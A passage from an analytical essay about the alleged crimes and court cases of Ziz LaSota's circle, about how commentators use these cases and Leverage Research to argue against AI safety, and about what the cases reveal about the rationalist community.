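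### The protest in Sonoma County

In November 2019 LaSota, Emma Borhanian and two others went to a retreat centre in Occidental, Sonoma County, to protest at a CFAR event. LaSota and Borhanian wore robes and masks, and some guests felt threatened. Somebody called 911, and the police arrived wrongly believing that the protesters had guns. They responded even more forcefully because a group of children was staying at the centre for a separate event. After arresting all four protesters, officers mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester with a hatchet and sent in a SWAT team to evacuate the site.

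The protesters accused CFAR's staff of "swatting" them, which means deliberately making a false report to send armed police after someone. The known facts fit an honest mistake by frightened people just as well. The four also sued Sonoma County in federal court. They alleged wrongful arrest and excessive force, and said that jail staff had withheld their medication and mocked them for being transgender. The court dismissed the suit. In 2026 one of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. Investigators have not linked this person to any of the killings, and the person has told an interviewer that they broke off contact with the others in 2022.

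After the protest, a member of the rationalist community anonymously published a warning that described LaSota's circle as a cult and coined the name "Zizians". Police and reporters now use the name, but it began as a hostile label, which helps explain why the people it refers to dislike it. LaSota's lawyers wrote in a court filing that she "eschews the term Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, according to WTOP News' *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026).

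The warning also shows that some rationalists publicly identified the danger before the first killing. Together with CFAR's decision to stop inviting LaSota, it is the best evidence against the idea that the community sheltered her. But the warning did not stop everyone from joining her. Ophelia Bauckholt, who went to a CFAR event in 2019, cut off her friends as late as autumn 2023.

In August 2022 Borhanian reported that LaSota had drowned in San Francisco Bay, and rescuers mounted a large search. LaSota, who still had an open criminal case over the protest, had staged the accident.

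### Six deaths in four incidents

The first of the six deaths came three months later. The table gives the four incidents with the charges that have followed.

| Date and place | Who died | Who faces charges over the death | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, 31 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, for murder | Trial set for January 2027 |
| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard Zajko, 72, and Rita Zajko, 69 | Their daughter Michelle Zajko, for first-degree murder and conspiracy | Charged in June 2026; she denies killing them |
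| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind, 82 | Maximilian Snyder, for murder | Still awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, 44, and Ophelia Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's murder | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |

**Vallejo, 2022.** Lind's tenants reportedly stopped paying rent during the pandemic and put locks on trailers meant for other people. He sued them for the unpaid rent. One of them allegedly brandished a knife at him, and he started carrying a pistol.

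Lind, who was 80, said that on 15 November they called him over to fix a water leak and attacked him. Somebody hit him on the head, and he came round with about fifty stab wounds, a deep cut to the back of his neck and a sword through his body. He also lost the sight of one eye. He drew his gun and shot two people, wounding one and killing Borhanian. According to the prosecution, as reported in apdillon's *Ziz cult members appear in court*, a blog post hostile to the group, Dao lured Lind to the spot, Dao and Borhanian stabbed him, and Leatham used the sword.

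Dao and Leatham are charged with murder over the death of a friend whom Lind shot. Prosecutors argue that the surviving attackers are responsible because their attack forced Lind to defend himself. The case has moved slowly, partly because a judge halted proceedings in December 2025 over one defendant's competency. In October 2026 a judge added a charge of attempted escape against one of the accused. Police were also in contact with LaSota during the investigation, although she had supposedly drowned in August, but they did not charge her.

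**Chester Heights.** Michelle Zajko had done bioinformatics research at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and had met some of LaSota's friends while interning at NASA in California. In 2021 she gave up her research and moved to rural Vermont. She was on bad terms with her parents, particularly her mother, who she said constantly criticised her and argued with her about religion and veganism.

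New Year's Eve 2022 was Zajko's thirtieth birthday. Her mother texted to wish her a happy birthday and apologise for whatever had come between them. Zajko did not reply. About nine hours later, at 11.29 p.m., a neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car arriving at the parents' house. Two minutes later it recorded a voice shouting what sounded like "Mom", then a cry of "Oh my God!" Troopers found the couple on 2 January in their daughter's childhood bedroom, both shot in the head. There were two 9mm shell casings near the bodies and no gun.

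Investigators suspected Zajko almost immediately but did not charge her for three and a half years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A former Delco woman tied to the Zizians extremist group* (2026) describes the evidence that led to the charge. Zajko had practised shooting behind her home in Vermont, and in late 2025 examiners concluded that casings found among the trees there came from the murder weapon. Detectives had also found cartridges in the house that matched those at the scene. They say she had hidden these and shown detectives a different type. Her phone held a list of things that "we" had got badly wrong, which, according to the police affidavit, included leaving the casings behind.

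If the casings match, they are strong evidence that the gun had been at Zajko's home, but they do not establish who fired it in Chester Heights. The district attorney, Tanner Rouse, acknowledged at his press conference that he had no "smoking gun". VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) reported that Rouse was certain Zajko had been in the house and arranged the killings, but less sure that she had pulled the trigger. He also said that the authorities did not yet know who her co-conspirators were. Investigators nonetheless wrote in the affidavit that they believe LaSota and another friend, Daniel Blank, travelled with her that day, and that all three left their phones in Vermont to avoid tracking. Neither LaSota nor Blank faces a murder charge.

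Zajko has denied the killings from the start. In a handwritten statement from jail, 20 pages long according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-Delco woman linked to extremist group denies killing her parents* (2025), she wrote, "The papers are lying." The following month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) published another passage, in which she insisted that she and her friends "aren't a murder cult". Her aunt remembers her saying at the funeral that she knew who had done it but would not give a name. Later, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, she suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. That is hard to reconcile with the missing gun, which someone else would have had to remove afterwards.

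The motive is unclear, and Rouse declined to guess. Anonymous sources told the Inquirer that the estate was worth several million dollars and that Zajko, an only child, may have expected to inherit it. A person close to her said that within weeks she asked a lawyer how to access it.

This case revealed that LaSota, who had been believed dead, was alive. In January 2023 she, Zajko and Blank travelled to Pennsylvania for the funeral, and police went to their hotel. LaSota refused to answer questions, and the police charged her with obstructing the investigation and disorderly conduct. She spent months in jail before a judge released her on unsecured bail, so she paid nothing up front. She came to court in August 2023 but missed a hearing that December, then disappeared for more than a year.

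Lind survived the 2022 attack and was expected to be an important witness against Dao and Leatham. On 17 January 2025, somebody stabbed him and cut his throat outside his property in Vallejo. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, and allege that he killed Lind to stop him testifying. The district attorney said Snyder could face the death penalty.

Speaking by phone from jail, Snyder dictated to reporters a statement of about 1,500 words addressed to Yudkowsky. He said he was a former follower of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky refused to read the statement, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." News editors often give the same reason for not printing a killer's manifesto, since others may try violence if it gets someone a hearing. The statement is good evidence both that Snyder came to these ideas through Yudkowsky's writing and that he had rejected Yudkowsky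 by the time he dictated it.

Three days after Lind's death, two more of LaSota's associates were in a car on Interstate 91 in Vermont, a few miles from the Canadian border. Teresa Youngblut was from Seattle. Bauckholt, whom some reports call by her former name, Felix, was a German mathematician who had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics and worked as a trader in New York. Federal agents had been watching them for about a week, after a hotel employee reported that they were wearing black tactical clothing and that one of them had a gun. They had told agents they were in Vermont to buy property.

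David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, stopped the car for an immigration check. A database appeared to show that Bauckholt's visa had expired, though it was current. Prosecutors allege that Youngblut drew a handgun and fired at least twice, and that Bauckholt tried to draw one too. An agent fired back, killing Bauckholt and wounding Youngblut. Maland also died at the scene. Inside the car, investigators found ammunition, a helmet, night-vision equipment and phones wrapped in aluminium foil.

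Youngblut initially faced lesser charges. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) links the later murder charge to the Trump administration's push for more federal executions. In September 2026, the court held its first hearing in more than a year, about what evidence the two sides must share. As of June, it had not set a trial date.

Federal prosecutors also accuse Zajko of lying to a Vermont gun dealer to buy firearms, and of giving Youngblut one that was used in the shooting. She says the government is framing Youngblut. In filings reported by The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, she argued that the authorities arrested her, LaSota and Blank to stop them from clearing Youngblut's name.

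### Links between the cases

Specific people and objects connect the four incidents, which is better evidence of a link than shared beliefs would be. Lind was a victim in the first incident and a witness in the case that followed. Borhanian had protested alongside LaSota in 2019. If the federal complaint is right, the guns in Vermont trace back to Zajko. Snyder and Youngblut, charged over killings three days and nearly three thousand miles apart, appear to have applied for a marriage licence together.

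All this makes coincidence very unlikely, but it does not establish that anyone was giving orders. Police describe LaSota as the group's leader, while Zajko calls her a close friend and rejects that word. No prosecutor has charged LaSota with any of the six deaths. Investigators believe she travelled to Chester Heights, which is the most serious allegation against her, and a grand jury or a trial may yet test it. LaSota's associates are accused of killing people, but the claim that "LaSota's cult killed six people" goes well beyond what anyone has proved so far.

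### Why the death counts differ

Most news organisations link the group to six deaths. Two of the dead were LaSota's associates, Borhanian, whom Lind shot, and Bauckholt, whom a federal agent shot. Members of the circle allegedly killed the other four, who were Lind, Maland and Zajko's parents. Prosecutors have brought murder charges over those four deaths and Borhanian's, for which they hold Dao and Leatham responsible. The charges therefore cover five deaths and do not support the phrase "six murders", which apdillon uses.

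Higher counts probably include suicides. Andy Ngo, a right-wing journalist with a book on the group, writes of "at least eight violent deaths" in *Lawyers for ‘Zizians’ Trans Death Cult Leader Withdraw, Delaying Case Again*. apdillon lists six killings and, separately, the suicides of Pasek and Jay Winterford, another person in LaSota's circle, which would bring the total to eight. Adding only Pasek's suicide, the better known of the two, would give seven. An account of the harm done around LaSota can reasonably include the suicides if it says so, but calling them "violent deaths" in an article about a "death cult" will lead most readers to assume eight homicides.

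### The Maryland cases

Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Blank on 16 February 2025 near Frostburg, in western Maryland, after a landowner found them living in box trucks on his property. Police said the three were carrying several guns and had LSD. By July, according to VTDigger's *Three linked to Zizians want joint trial* (2025), LaSota faced 12 state charges, Zajko 17 and Blank 15, for trespassing and for gun and drug offences.

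LaSota's lawyers have a respectable argument that the search was unlawful. They say that the landowner had given the three until the next day to leave, so they were not trespassing, and that the police searched the trucks without a warrant. Prosecutors reply that the police had probable cause for the arrests even if the landowner had agreed to wait. If a court sided with the defence, it could exclude the guns and drugs from trial, which would leave prosecutors with little of their case.

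No jury has heard the case. The trial was due to begin in February 2026, then in June, then in October. Zajko caused one of the delays by firing her lawyer. LaSota complained in January that the state was violating the defendants' right to a speedy trial, and accused prosecutors of pressing them to commit perjury by accepting plea deals. Ngo reports in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that the state suspended its case against LaSota in August. He says that Blank's case is suspended too, and that the court has lifted all restrictions on Blank. Ngo is openly hostile to the group, which is a reason to believe him here, since the news is good for the defendants.

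He also says Blank had been free on bond since February, but the Inquirer reported in June that all three were still in custody. Blank was evidently out by October, when LaSota's lawyer asked a federal court to release her into Blank's care.

That request belonged to a separate federal case, in which LaSota is accused of possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive. The maximum sentence is 15 years. She pleaded not guilty in November 2025. The following March, her lawyer Gary Proctor told Judge James Bredar that she might be mentally unfit to stand trial. Proctor said she could not follow the proceedings, had equated being a fugitive with being transgender, and had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. LaSota objected in court, pointing out that Proctor had earlier vouched for her competency. Bredar ordered an evaluation. In July LaSota and her lawyers agreed they should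 part, citing an "active conflict".

*Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that LaSota won the right to defend herself on 12 November 2026. Bredar told her that she was making a big mistake. A defendant has to be competent to give up a lawyer, so he had presumably decided by then that she was competent. LaSota told him that the trial would be a "sham", and that in detention she had suffered attacks and extortion and had struggled to get access to lawyers and documents.

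Her trial is set for 8 March 2027. Her last lawyer estimated that a conviction would bring 15 to 21 months under the sentencing guidelines, and by October she had been in custody for about 20 months. The jury will decide whether she was a fugitive with a gun, but its verdict will not determine who killed Lind, Maland or the Zajkos.

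## Who uses these cases against AI safety, and what do they argue?

Most of the people who have used Leverage Research and the Zizians against AI safety are journalists and newsletter writers. Neither case seems to come up much in lobbying, congressional hearings or election campaigns, and a senior official who attacked the AI safety movement in 2025 talked about its money instead. The writers have very different aims. A few oppose AI regulation. Others distrust all of Silicon Valley, including AI companies, and some are only mildly interested in AI and bring up the Zizians to argue about transgender people or the loss of religious faith.

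### Opponents of regulation

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, connects these cases to AI safety most directly. She has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of extinction from AI and the donors who fund them. Her essay *The Rationality Trap* is subtitled "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", which is also the title of Brennan's article from inside the community. Weiss-Blatt's answer is much harsher than Brennan's. She blames "apocalyptic consequentialism", in which she argues that figures such as Yudkowsky raise the stakes until the end seems to justify any means.

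Weiss-Blatt quoted that passage again in late 2025, in the Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. The activist was Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, a protest group with four full-time members and about fifteen volunteers. According to the group, Kirchner assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds, and his statements renouncing nonviolence made the member fear he might get a weapon and use it on AI company staff. Stop AI expelled him and told the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November, and the police were still looking for Kirchner in early December. Weiss-Blatt reminded readers that the "Doomers" already had a "murder cult" in the Zizians, and said she hoped such things would remain rare.

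An essay in the newsletter From the New World tells LaSota's story at length and mentions in passing that CFAR has "a long story related to cultlike practices". The essay is almost certainly by Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter. Another newsletter, The Carousel, introduced him as tracking the "trans vegan AI murder cult". Chau also founded a think tank, Alliance for the Future, and as its executive director wrote an article for Reason against what the headline called California's "doomsday-driven AI bill". There is no sign that he was a registered lobbyist or used the Zizians in his policy advocacy. He may have left the job by May 2025, when notes to his podcast on Play Podcasts referred to "my time in DC".

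Chau also has reasons for opposing regulation that don't depend on the Zizians. According to the podcast directory Chartable's summary of an interview, he argued that "doomers" rely on flawed analogies and know little about the technology.

The official was David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and he used a different part of Weiss-Blatt's work. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, a report for Fortune, Roytburg (2025) writes that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research on donors, along with polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Roytburg's report mentions neither the Zizians nor Leverage. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, also criticized AI doomerism without citing either group. *Why E/Acc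 Feels Psychopathic*, by Clarke, quotes him calling its "inner party" "a Berkeley lifestyle grift".

This complaint about money is in tension with the complaint about violence. A grifter does not believe what he is selling, while Weiss-Blatt worries about people who believe it so completely that they might kill. Andreessen reconciles the two with an "outer party" of young people who believe the propaganda and ruin their lives. But Kirchner's group, Stop AI, does not fit that picture well. Weiss-Blatt herself points out in the Techdirt article that Stop AI gets none of the big effective altruist money, and that its account called Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a "pro-extinction murderer".

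### Critics of Silicon Valley

Max Read, who writes the newsletter Read Max, treats the Zizians as one product of a larger scene. He calls rationalism a "breeding ground" for cult-like groups and thinks it descends more from Scientology, the self-improvement courses of the 1970s and the Manson Family than from the rationalists of the Enlightenment. He also says rationalism does not necessarily lead to violence.

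In March 2025, The Nation's *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us* went further and made AI central to its account of the Zizians. It says the group justified itself variously by anarchism, libertarianism and veganism, but always feared that AI could wipe out humanity. It also stresses that the same forums influence Peter Thiel and Elon Musk.

New Humanist asks how "a movement grounded in logic and altruism" could "misfire so badly", and says the answer may matter beyond the Zizians. Its other example is Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, who it says was also affiliated with the online rationalists. The magazine admits that Mangione's motives are unclear. Even if rationalist writing influenced the killer, the victim ran a health insurer, so the killing is no evidence of whether fear of AI leads to violence.

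Others make the link mostly through a headline or a reference. Ingram, in *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?*, takes for granted in the title that it did. Morris, in *DeepSeek and the AI Murder Cult*, treats effective altruists and rationalists as very nearly the same people, which makes it easy to pass the blame from one to the other. Even a patent-law blog has joined in: Borella (2025) cites the Zizians in notes that also cover longtermism, Pascal's wager and Roko's basilisk. (The basilisk is a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI tortures people who did not help to create it.)

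None of this helps the AI industry much. A reader who accepted The Nation's account would trust Thiel and Musk less, and would be unlikely to conclude that their companies need less supervision.

### Writers on gender and religion

Andy Ngo's book *The Zizians: Inside a Trans Death Cult* came out in autumn 2026 and is now the main source for right-wing commentary on the case. The book is about transgender identity, but reviewers have also brought up AI. PJ Media's *Andy Ngo's 'The Zizians'* (2026) describes LaSota as mixing effective altruism, "AI doomerism, trans confusion, and veganism" with a death cult like Charles Manson's. The review doesn't examine which of these caused the harm.

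Robert Malone, the physician behind Malone News, uses the Zizians to argue that clever people who give up religion are liable to invent a replacement. Malone concedes that they are "not representative of rationalists or AI researchers generally" and soon moves on to the fortunes AI is creating and what believers might do with so much money and political influence. The essay's list of eight new quasi-religious movements includes the AI accelerationists, who want rapid development with few restrictions. If holding such beliefs is a reason to distrust people on policy, it applies to opponents of AI safety too.

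### Four separate arguments

These writers use four arguments, usually together. The table gives the strongest version of each that the material supports, including some steps the writers leave unstated.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Someone who expects AI to kill everyone soon can justify almost any act that might prevent it. Warnings of this kind reach a very large audience, and a few people in it are unstable. | Talk of imminent doom will get people hurt, so those who spread it should stop or tone it down. |
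| Repeated cults | One fairly small community has produced several harmful groups. The habits of thought that drew people into those groups also convinced the community about AI. | The community's judgement about AI is poor. |
| Responsibility | Rationalist leaders set the stakes and the tone. Their organisations supplied meeting places, methods and recruits, and handled warnings badly. | The leaders and organisations share the blame for the harm. |
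| Credibility | Lawmakers cannot check forecasts about future AI for themselves and have to trust the forecasters to some extent. These forecasters are reckless, gullible or to blame for serious harm. | Lawmakers should give their proposals less weight. |

**Violence.** The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* argues that belief in AI doom places "no logical ceiling on justified action". It challenges believers to explain why they should stick to petitions if an AI company really is about to end the human race and petitions and elections have failed to stop it. This argument can succeed even if nearly all believers are peaceful and the warnings about AI are true.

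The Dossier was responding to an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw an incendiary device at the house and set fire to a gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, who was 20 and had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI. Transformer adds that officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing other AI executives' names and home addresses, and that he had written online about the extinction risk from AI. This is much better evidence for the argument than anything known about the Zizians. But the Dossier weakens its case by counting a shooting outside Altman's house the same weekend as part of the same wave. According to Transformer, the two people arrested over the shooting had no reported connection to Moreno-Gama, and police released them pending investigation.

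The Dossier does not mention the Zizians, and it credits PauseAI and Stop AI for condemning the attack. But it asks them to explain why violence would be wrong if everything else failed. John Sherman, a podcaster who had interviewed Kirchner, gave one reason when he publicly begged Kirchner not to hurt anyone. He said violence "would fail miserably" and damage the movement. That is probably true, but the reason would no longer apply if violence ever looked likely to work. A plain rule against killing people would hold up better. People can keep such a rule even if they think AI is quite likely to cause extinction. The lack of any limit on what can be justified comes from a strict utilitarianism in which a large enough harm outweighs everything else, and they can reject that theory.

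Weiss-Blatt deserves some credit for asking on Twitter in December 2024, almost a year before the OpenAI lockdown, whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber". She had good reason to ask, because Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other main organiser, had written that September that if society treated AGI developers in proportion to the danger they pose, "many would have a bullet put through their head". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The group says it is committed to nonviolence, but a reader could easily take his statement as permission for violence.

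The Zizians are much weaker evidence for the argument from violence. Members of LaSota's circle allegedly killed four people: a landlord, a member's parents, and a Border Patrol agent. Prosecutors do not appear to have offered fear of AI as a motive for any of the deaths, although The Nation writes that only the Zizians have "allegedly murdered anyone because of" their fears about AI. Leverage does not support the argument, since nobody there killed anyone and hardly anyone there worked on AI.

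Leverage matters more to the argument that the community repeatedly produces cults. Brennan, writing from inside the community, counts "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs, and says that some did no harm beyond bad opinions. The harmful ones include Leverage, the Zizians and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival led by Brent Dill, an alleged rapist. The camp built a metaphysical system out of a tabletop role-playing game.

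A count alone would not discredit anybody's views on AI, but Read Max gives a reason to distrust rationalists' judgment. It describes the sort of person rationalism attracts as convinced of their own inadequacy, eager for friends and self-improvement, and "endlessly persuadable by sophistry". Most people can dismiss an argument because it sounds nuts, which Read thinks is an important skill for avoiding cults, but rationalists train themselves out of it. The journalist Io Dodds, who considers herself close to the rationalists, told New Humanist that most people have a "little alarm" that goes off when a series of apparently logical steps leads somewhere monstrous, and that some of the Zizians may have learned to silence it.

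Read also calls the belief in a coming superintelligence the most famous product of this way of thinking. If he is right, the same weakness explains both the cults and the fear of AI, and the argument becomes a claim about how the rationalists reached their conclusion rather than guilt by association. This is the most interesting of the four arguments, and it could be partly right. But people who won't dismiss strange arguments will accept some bad ones and also notice some good ones early, and the existence of Leverage doesn't help anyone tell whether the argument about AI is good or bad. Many people outside the community have since come to worry about AI without reading the Sequences.

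Most people who make this argument don't extend it to AI policy. Read concludes only that the scene is "culty". Ian Leslie, who repeats Brennan's count in his newsletter The Ruffian, says the Zizians are "not wholly anomalous" but also that most rationalists are appalled by them. Brennan is still a member of the community and wants it to improve.

The best evidence for the argument about responsibility is a case unrelated to LaSota. Read Max quotes earlier reporting on Dill, who volunteered and worked for CFAR. In 2018 two people accused him of having abused them when they were 19 and he was about twice their age. A CFAR committee had looked into earlier claims against him, largely cleared him, and described him as an "ally" and "an important community hub and driver". After an outcry, CFAR called its response "terribly inadequate", disbanded the committee and banned him from its events.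 Dill did not respond to the reporters' requests for comment.

An organisation that behaved this way can fairly be blamed for it. It is harder to make the same charge about the Zizians, because CFAR had stopped inviting LaSota, and a rationalist published a warning about her circle three years before the first killing. Weiss-Blatt blames leaders for what they taught, so her version of the charge does not depend on how CFAR treated individuals. But she then needs to show that the teaching caused the violence, which raises the difficulty about motive again.

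People who hold an institution responsible for the Zizians disagree about which one. *Media Fear to Tackle Trans Death Cult No Matter the Body Count*, Cashill's review of Ngo's book, quotes Ngo on "years of targeted mass radicalization" by a well-funded far left. LGB Courage Coalition's review, *Who Along the Way Said Yes?*, points to the clinics that prescribed hormones to members of the group. Neither review blames MIRI or CFAR.

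An argument about credibility would connect the cases to legislation, and Weiss-Blatt comes closest to making one. Her Techdirt article moves from Kirchner and the Zizians to the complaint that "imagined dystopian fears" have led to "real dystopian 'solutions'". One of these was a since-deleted Stop AI proposal to imprison for life anyone who exceeded a cap on the computing power used for neural networks. Weiss-Blatt notes that dozens of existing models exceeded that cap in training. Her objection is good because the proposal is extreme, and the Zizian case adds nothing to it.

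In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) also questions Yudkowsky's credentials. She complains that a documentary gave him equal standing with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and describes him as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". He did write one, but he has also worked on AI safety for more than twenty years, which is relevant to how far readers should trust him.

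Some warnings about AI depend on trusting the person who makes them, so that person's record is relevant. Few members of Congress, for example, can judge a forecast for themselves. The forecaster's friends matter less the more a proposal rests on published experiments or on evidence from people with no ties to Berkeley. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a similar point about the donors when he told Roytburg that AI does not become less risky because some rich people think it is risky.

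Talking Points Memo is unusual in attacking the community but explicitly rejecting the conclusion that AI is therefore fine. The writer finds the ideas of effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists (which he abbreviates as "ERL") absurd, and says it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many people who fear AI hold them. But he adds that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

### What the labels do

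Much of the inference comes from the choice of words, before anyone states an argument. "AI murder cult" appears in Morris's headline and in The Carousel's introduction of Chau. The phrase could mean a cult that kills because of AI or a cult of AI researchers, and neither is established. The Nation itself points out that LaSota was not writing AI software from day to day, and the organisations her circle protested against were trying to make AI safe. According to From the New World, she accused MIRI of starting an AI arms race under the guise of preventing one, an accusation some of MIRI's present critics also make.

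The phrase "AI safety" can also mislead. Ngo lists the group's ideology as rationalist philosophy, transgenderism, AI safety, anarchism, veganism and revenge. Calling LaSota an "AI safety advocate" correctly describes what she hoped to do in 2016, but readers will probably imagine somebody with a job in the field. A writer could equally use the same list to call her an animal welfare advocate, and few people would think worse of a law on battery cages because of her.

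Weiss-Blatt similarly uses "doomer" to cover Yudkowsky, Stop AI and the Zizians. To her credit, she warns readers in a footnote not to confuse Stop AI with PauseAI or ControlAI.

Accounts of Leverage usually mislead by leaving things out. Leslie introduces it immediately after the Zizians as a group that "aims to literally take over the world" and practises something like Scientology on its employees. He uses the present tense, although Leverage 1.0 broke up in 2019, and does not say what the group worked on. Readers who have just learned that rationalists worry about superintelligence will naturally assume that the plan involved AI, a subject most of Leverage's members had ruled out. Read Max invites the same mistake by quoting Zoe Curzi on Leverage's "Alignment Group" after introducing "alignment" as a worry about AI.

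### Ngo and The Nation

Ngo and The Nation draw on the same arrests and blog, but each places the killers in the other's political camp. The Nation says the Zizians are "hardly leftists" and traces them to "the tech-addled libertarian politics of Silicon Valley". It accuses the right-wing press of using the deaths to stir up hostility to trans people while President Trump was signing orders to limit their rights. Ngo says in Cashill's review that the members were "ideologically aligned with the political Left", and that this made the story "kryptonite for liberal media".

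*The Nation* and Ngo warn readers about different people. *The Nation* sees danger in a fear of AI that the Zizians share with some of the most powerful men in technology. Ngo, in *The Trans Cult Story Everyone Should Be Paying Attention To*, says the case reveals "larger trends, like trans parricide", meaning the killing of parents by their trans children. The Zizian case includes one alleged example, which Michelle Zajko denies.

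In The Blaze's *Andy Ngo exposes the Zizians* (2026), Ngo calls the group "big AI doomer-type people", but he does not make much of the point. According to Cashill's summary of Ngo's book, the best-known one on the Zizians, LaSota became radical after leaving a "largely apolitical" rationalist community. Ngo mostly blames people other than the rationalists, which limits the book's use as evidence against AI safety.

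Neither side has shown that its preferred explanation accounts for the radicalisation of LaSota's circle. Fear of AI may have been constant within the circle, but it was just as constant among the rationalists who shunned LaSota. Most of the circle were trans or non-binary, but so were other people in the community who kept away from it. Ngo also shifts between explanations. In a single interview with The Blaze, he says that trans ideology was "very central" to how the group was radicalised, that its members were militant vegans "at its core", and that a sense of persecution was "very central" to their worldview.

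Ngo and the LGB Courage Coalition's reviewer both suggest that cross-sex hormones played a part in the violence. Ngo says there is some research on hormones and aggression. But some of the circle took estrogen and others took testosterone, so a single effect on temperament is unlikely to explain everyone's behavior. The reviewer had started with a different theory, that this was "a particularly angry men's movement", and listed computer science, artificial intelligence and the killings as typically male pursuits.

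New Humanist combines the two explanations more plausibly. It suggests that being trans mattered because members felt excluded from the rationalist mainstream, which left them isolated, short of money and constantly in each other's company. In those conditions, it suggests, ideas that other rationalists treated as thought experiments became far more intense. Dodds found that her need to devote her life to the cause faded as her transition went on and she became more settled. Ophelia Bauckholt fits this theory poorly, because she had a well-paid trading job in New York and friends outside the circle, and she gave them up.

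## What weaknesses in the rationalist community do the cases reveal?

Rationalists have their own explanations for why such groups formed among them, which are often more useful than outsiders' because the people giving them know who lived where and what everyone did all day. The fullest comes from Brennan, who interviewed ten people associated with groups in or near the community, including Leverage Research, the Zizians and the Burning Man camp Black Lotus. Brennan also spoke to people who remembered the community's early years.

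The interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties get honest answers from people who often distrust journalists, but they also give Brennan reasons to be gentle. Interviews with ten people can suggest how a group goes wrong, but not how often this happens. The evidence is weakest for the Zizians, because Brennan found no former members to interview and admits that any account of their internal life is speculation.

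Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the members' beliefs had done the damage and that isolation had made it worse. Academics who study abusive groups, by contrast, often treat beliefs as secondary to threats, lost sleep and isolation. Brennan extends the interviewees' explanation to the Zizians, attributing the group's violence to an obscure version of decision theory.

### Black Lotus

The camp's leader, Brent Dill, and his followers borrowed ideas from *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game in which magicians reshape reality through belief. They used these ideas as a guide to ignoring social norms and taking charge of their lives. Dill supposedly understood the system best, which gave him a great deal of control over everyone else who used it.

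Dill taught that people nearly always act from hidden selfish motives, men mostly to get sex and women mostly to get resources for their children. Whenever someone outside the camp made a choice, he would explain it as selfish. If an outsider was popular, he would find or invent a way that person exploited the weak. One interviewee considered this teaching the worst harm of Black Lotus, worse than the alleged sexual boundary violations and coerced drug use, and needed a long time to trust people again.

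When someone objected to his behaviour, Dill would ask several followers to talk to them. If three of the followers told him he was in the wrong and a fourth took his side, he sent the fourth, so the person complaining would never learn that most of the others agreed with them.

Yet Dill told one member, who had been stuck in a dead-end job for years, that he was smart enough to run the camp's construction. The member was soon working sixteen-hour days in charge of about a dozen people, and he was good at it. Another member still cherishes what the camp was like when Dill wasn't there.

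If they are right, removing Dill would have fixed most of what was wrong with Black Lotus. Leverage would have been harder to repair. Interviewees from Leverage told Brennan that there was no single wrongdoer, and that in the worst groups everyone was both victim and perpetrator. A trainer might wear somebody down in a six-hour debugging session while losing sleep to panic attacks that her own sessions had caused. This account understates Geoff Anders's responsibility, since he rebuked the colleague who raised safety concerns and had staff hide things from one another. But the fear of contagious "objects" seems to have spread from colleague to colleague without anyone ordering it.

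### Who comes, and what they hope for

Brennan partly blames the Sequences for implying that rationalists have discovered an art of thinking that can solve readers' problems and admit them to a small elite shaping humanity's future. Brennan says this is untrue. Some newcomers want an authority who will make them perfect by changing how they think, then assign them a part in the plan. Instead they find ordinary people whose techniques they could have learned from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Yudkowsky shows little interest in being a guru, so anyone who still wants one has to find somebody else.

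The promise appeals most to people whose lives are going badly. According to Brennan, most members of the harmful groups were in precarious positions, for example because they were mentally ill, out of work or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep. Transgender people were especially likely to join, since their families often cut them off and the group could feel like a refuge.

People in this position are easier to mistreat and find it harder to leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, told Brennan that one person can have a very good experience of an organisation and another a very bad one, and that a major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. This fits Leverage, where prevlev anon felt free to move out of the building while some colleagues depended on their jobs for a home and a visa.

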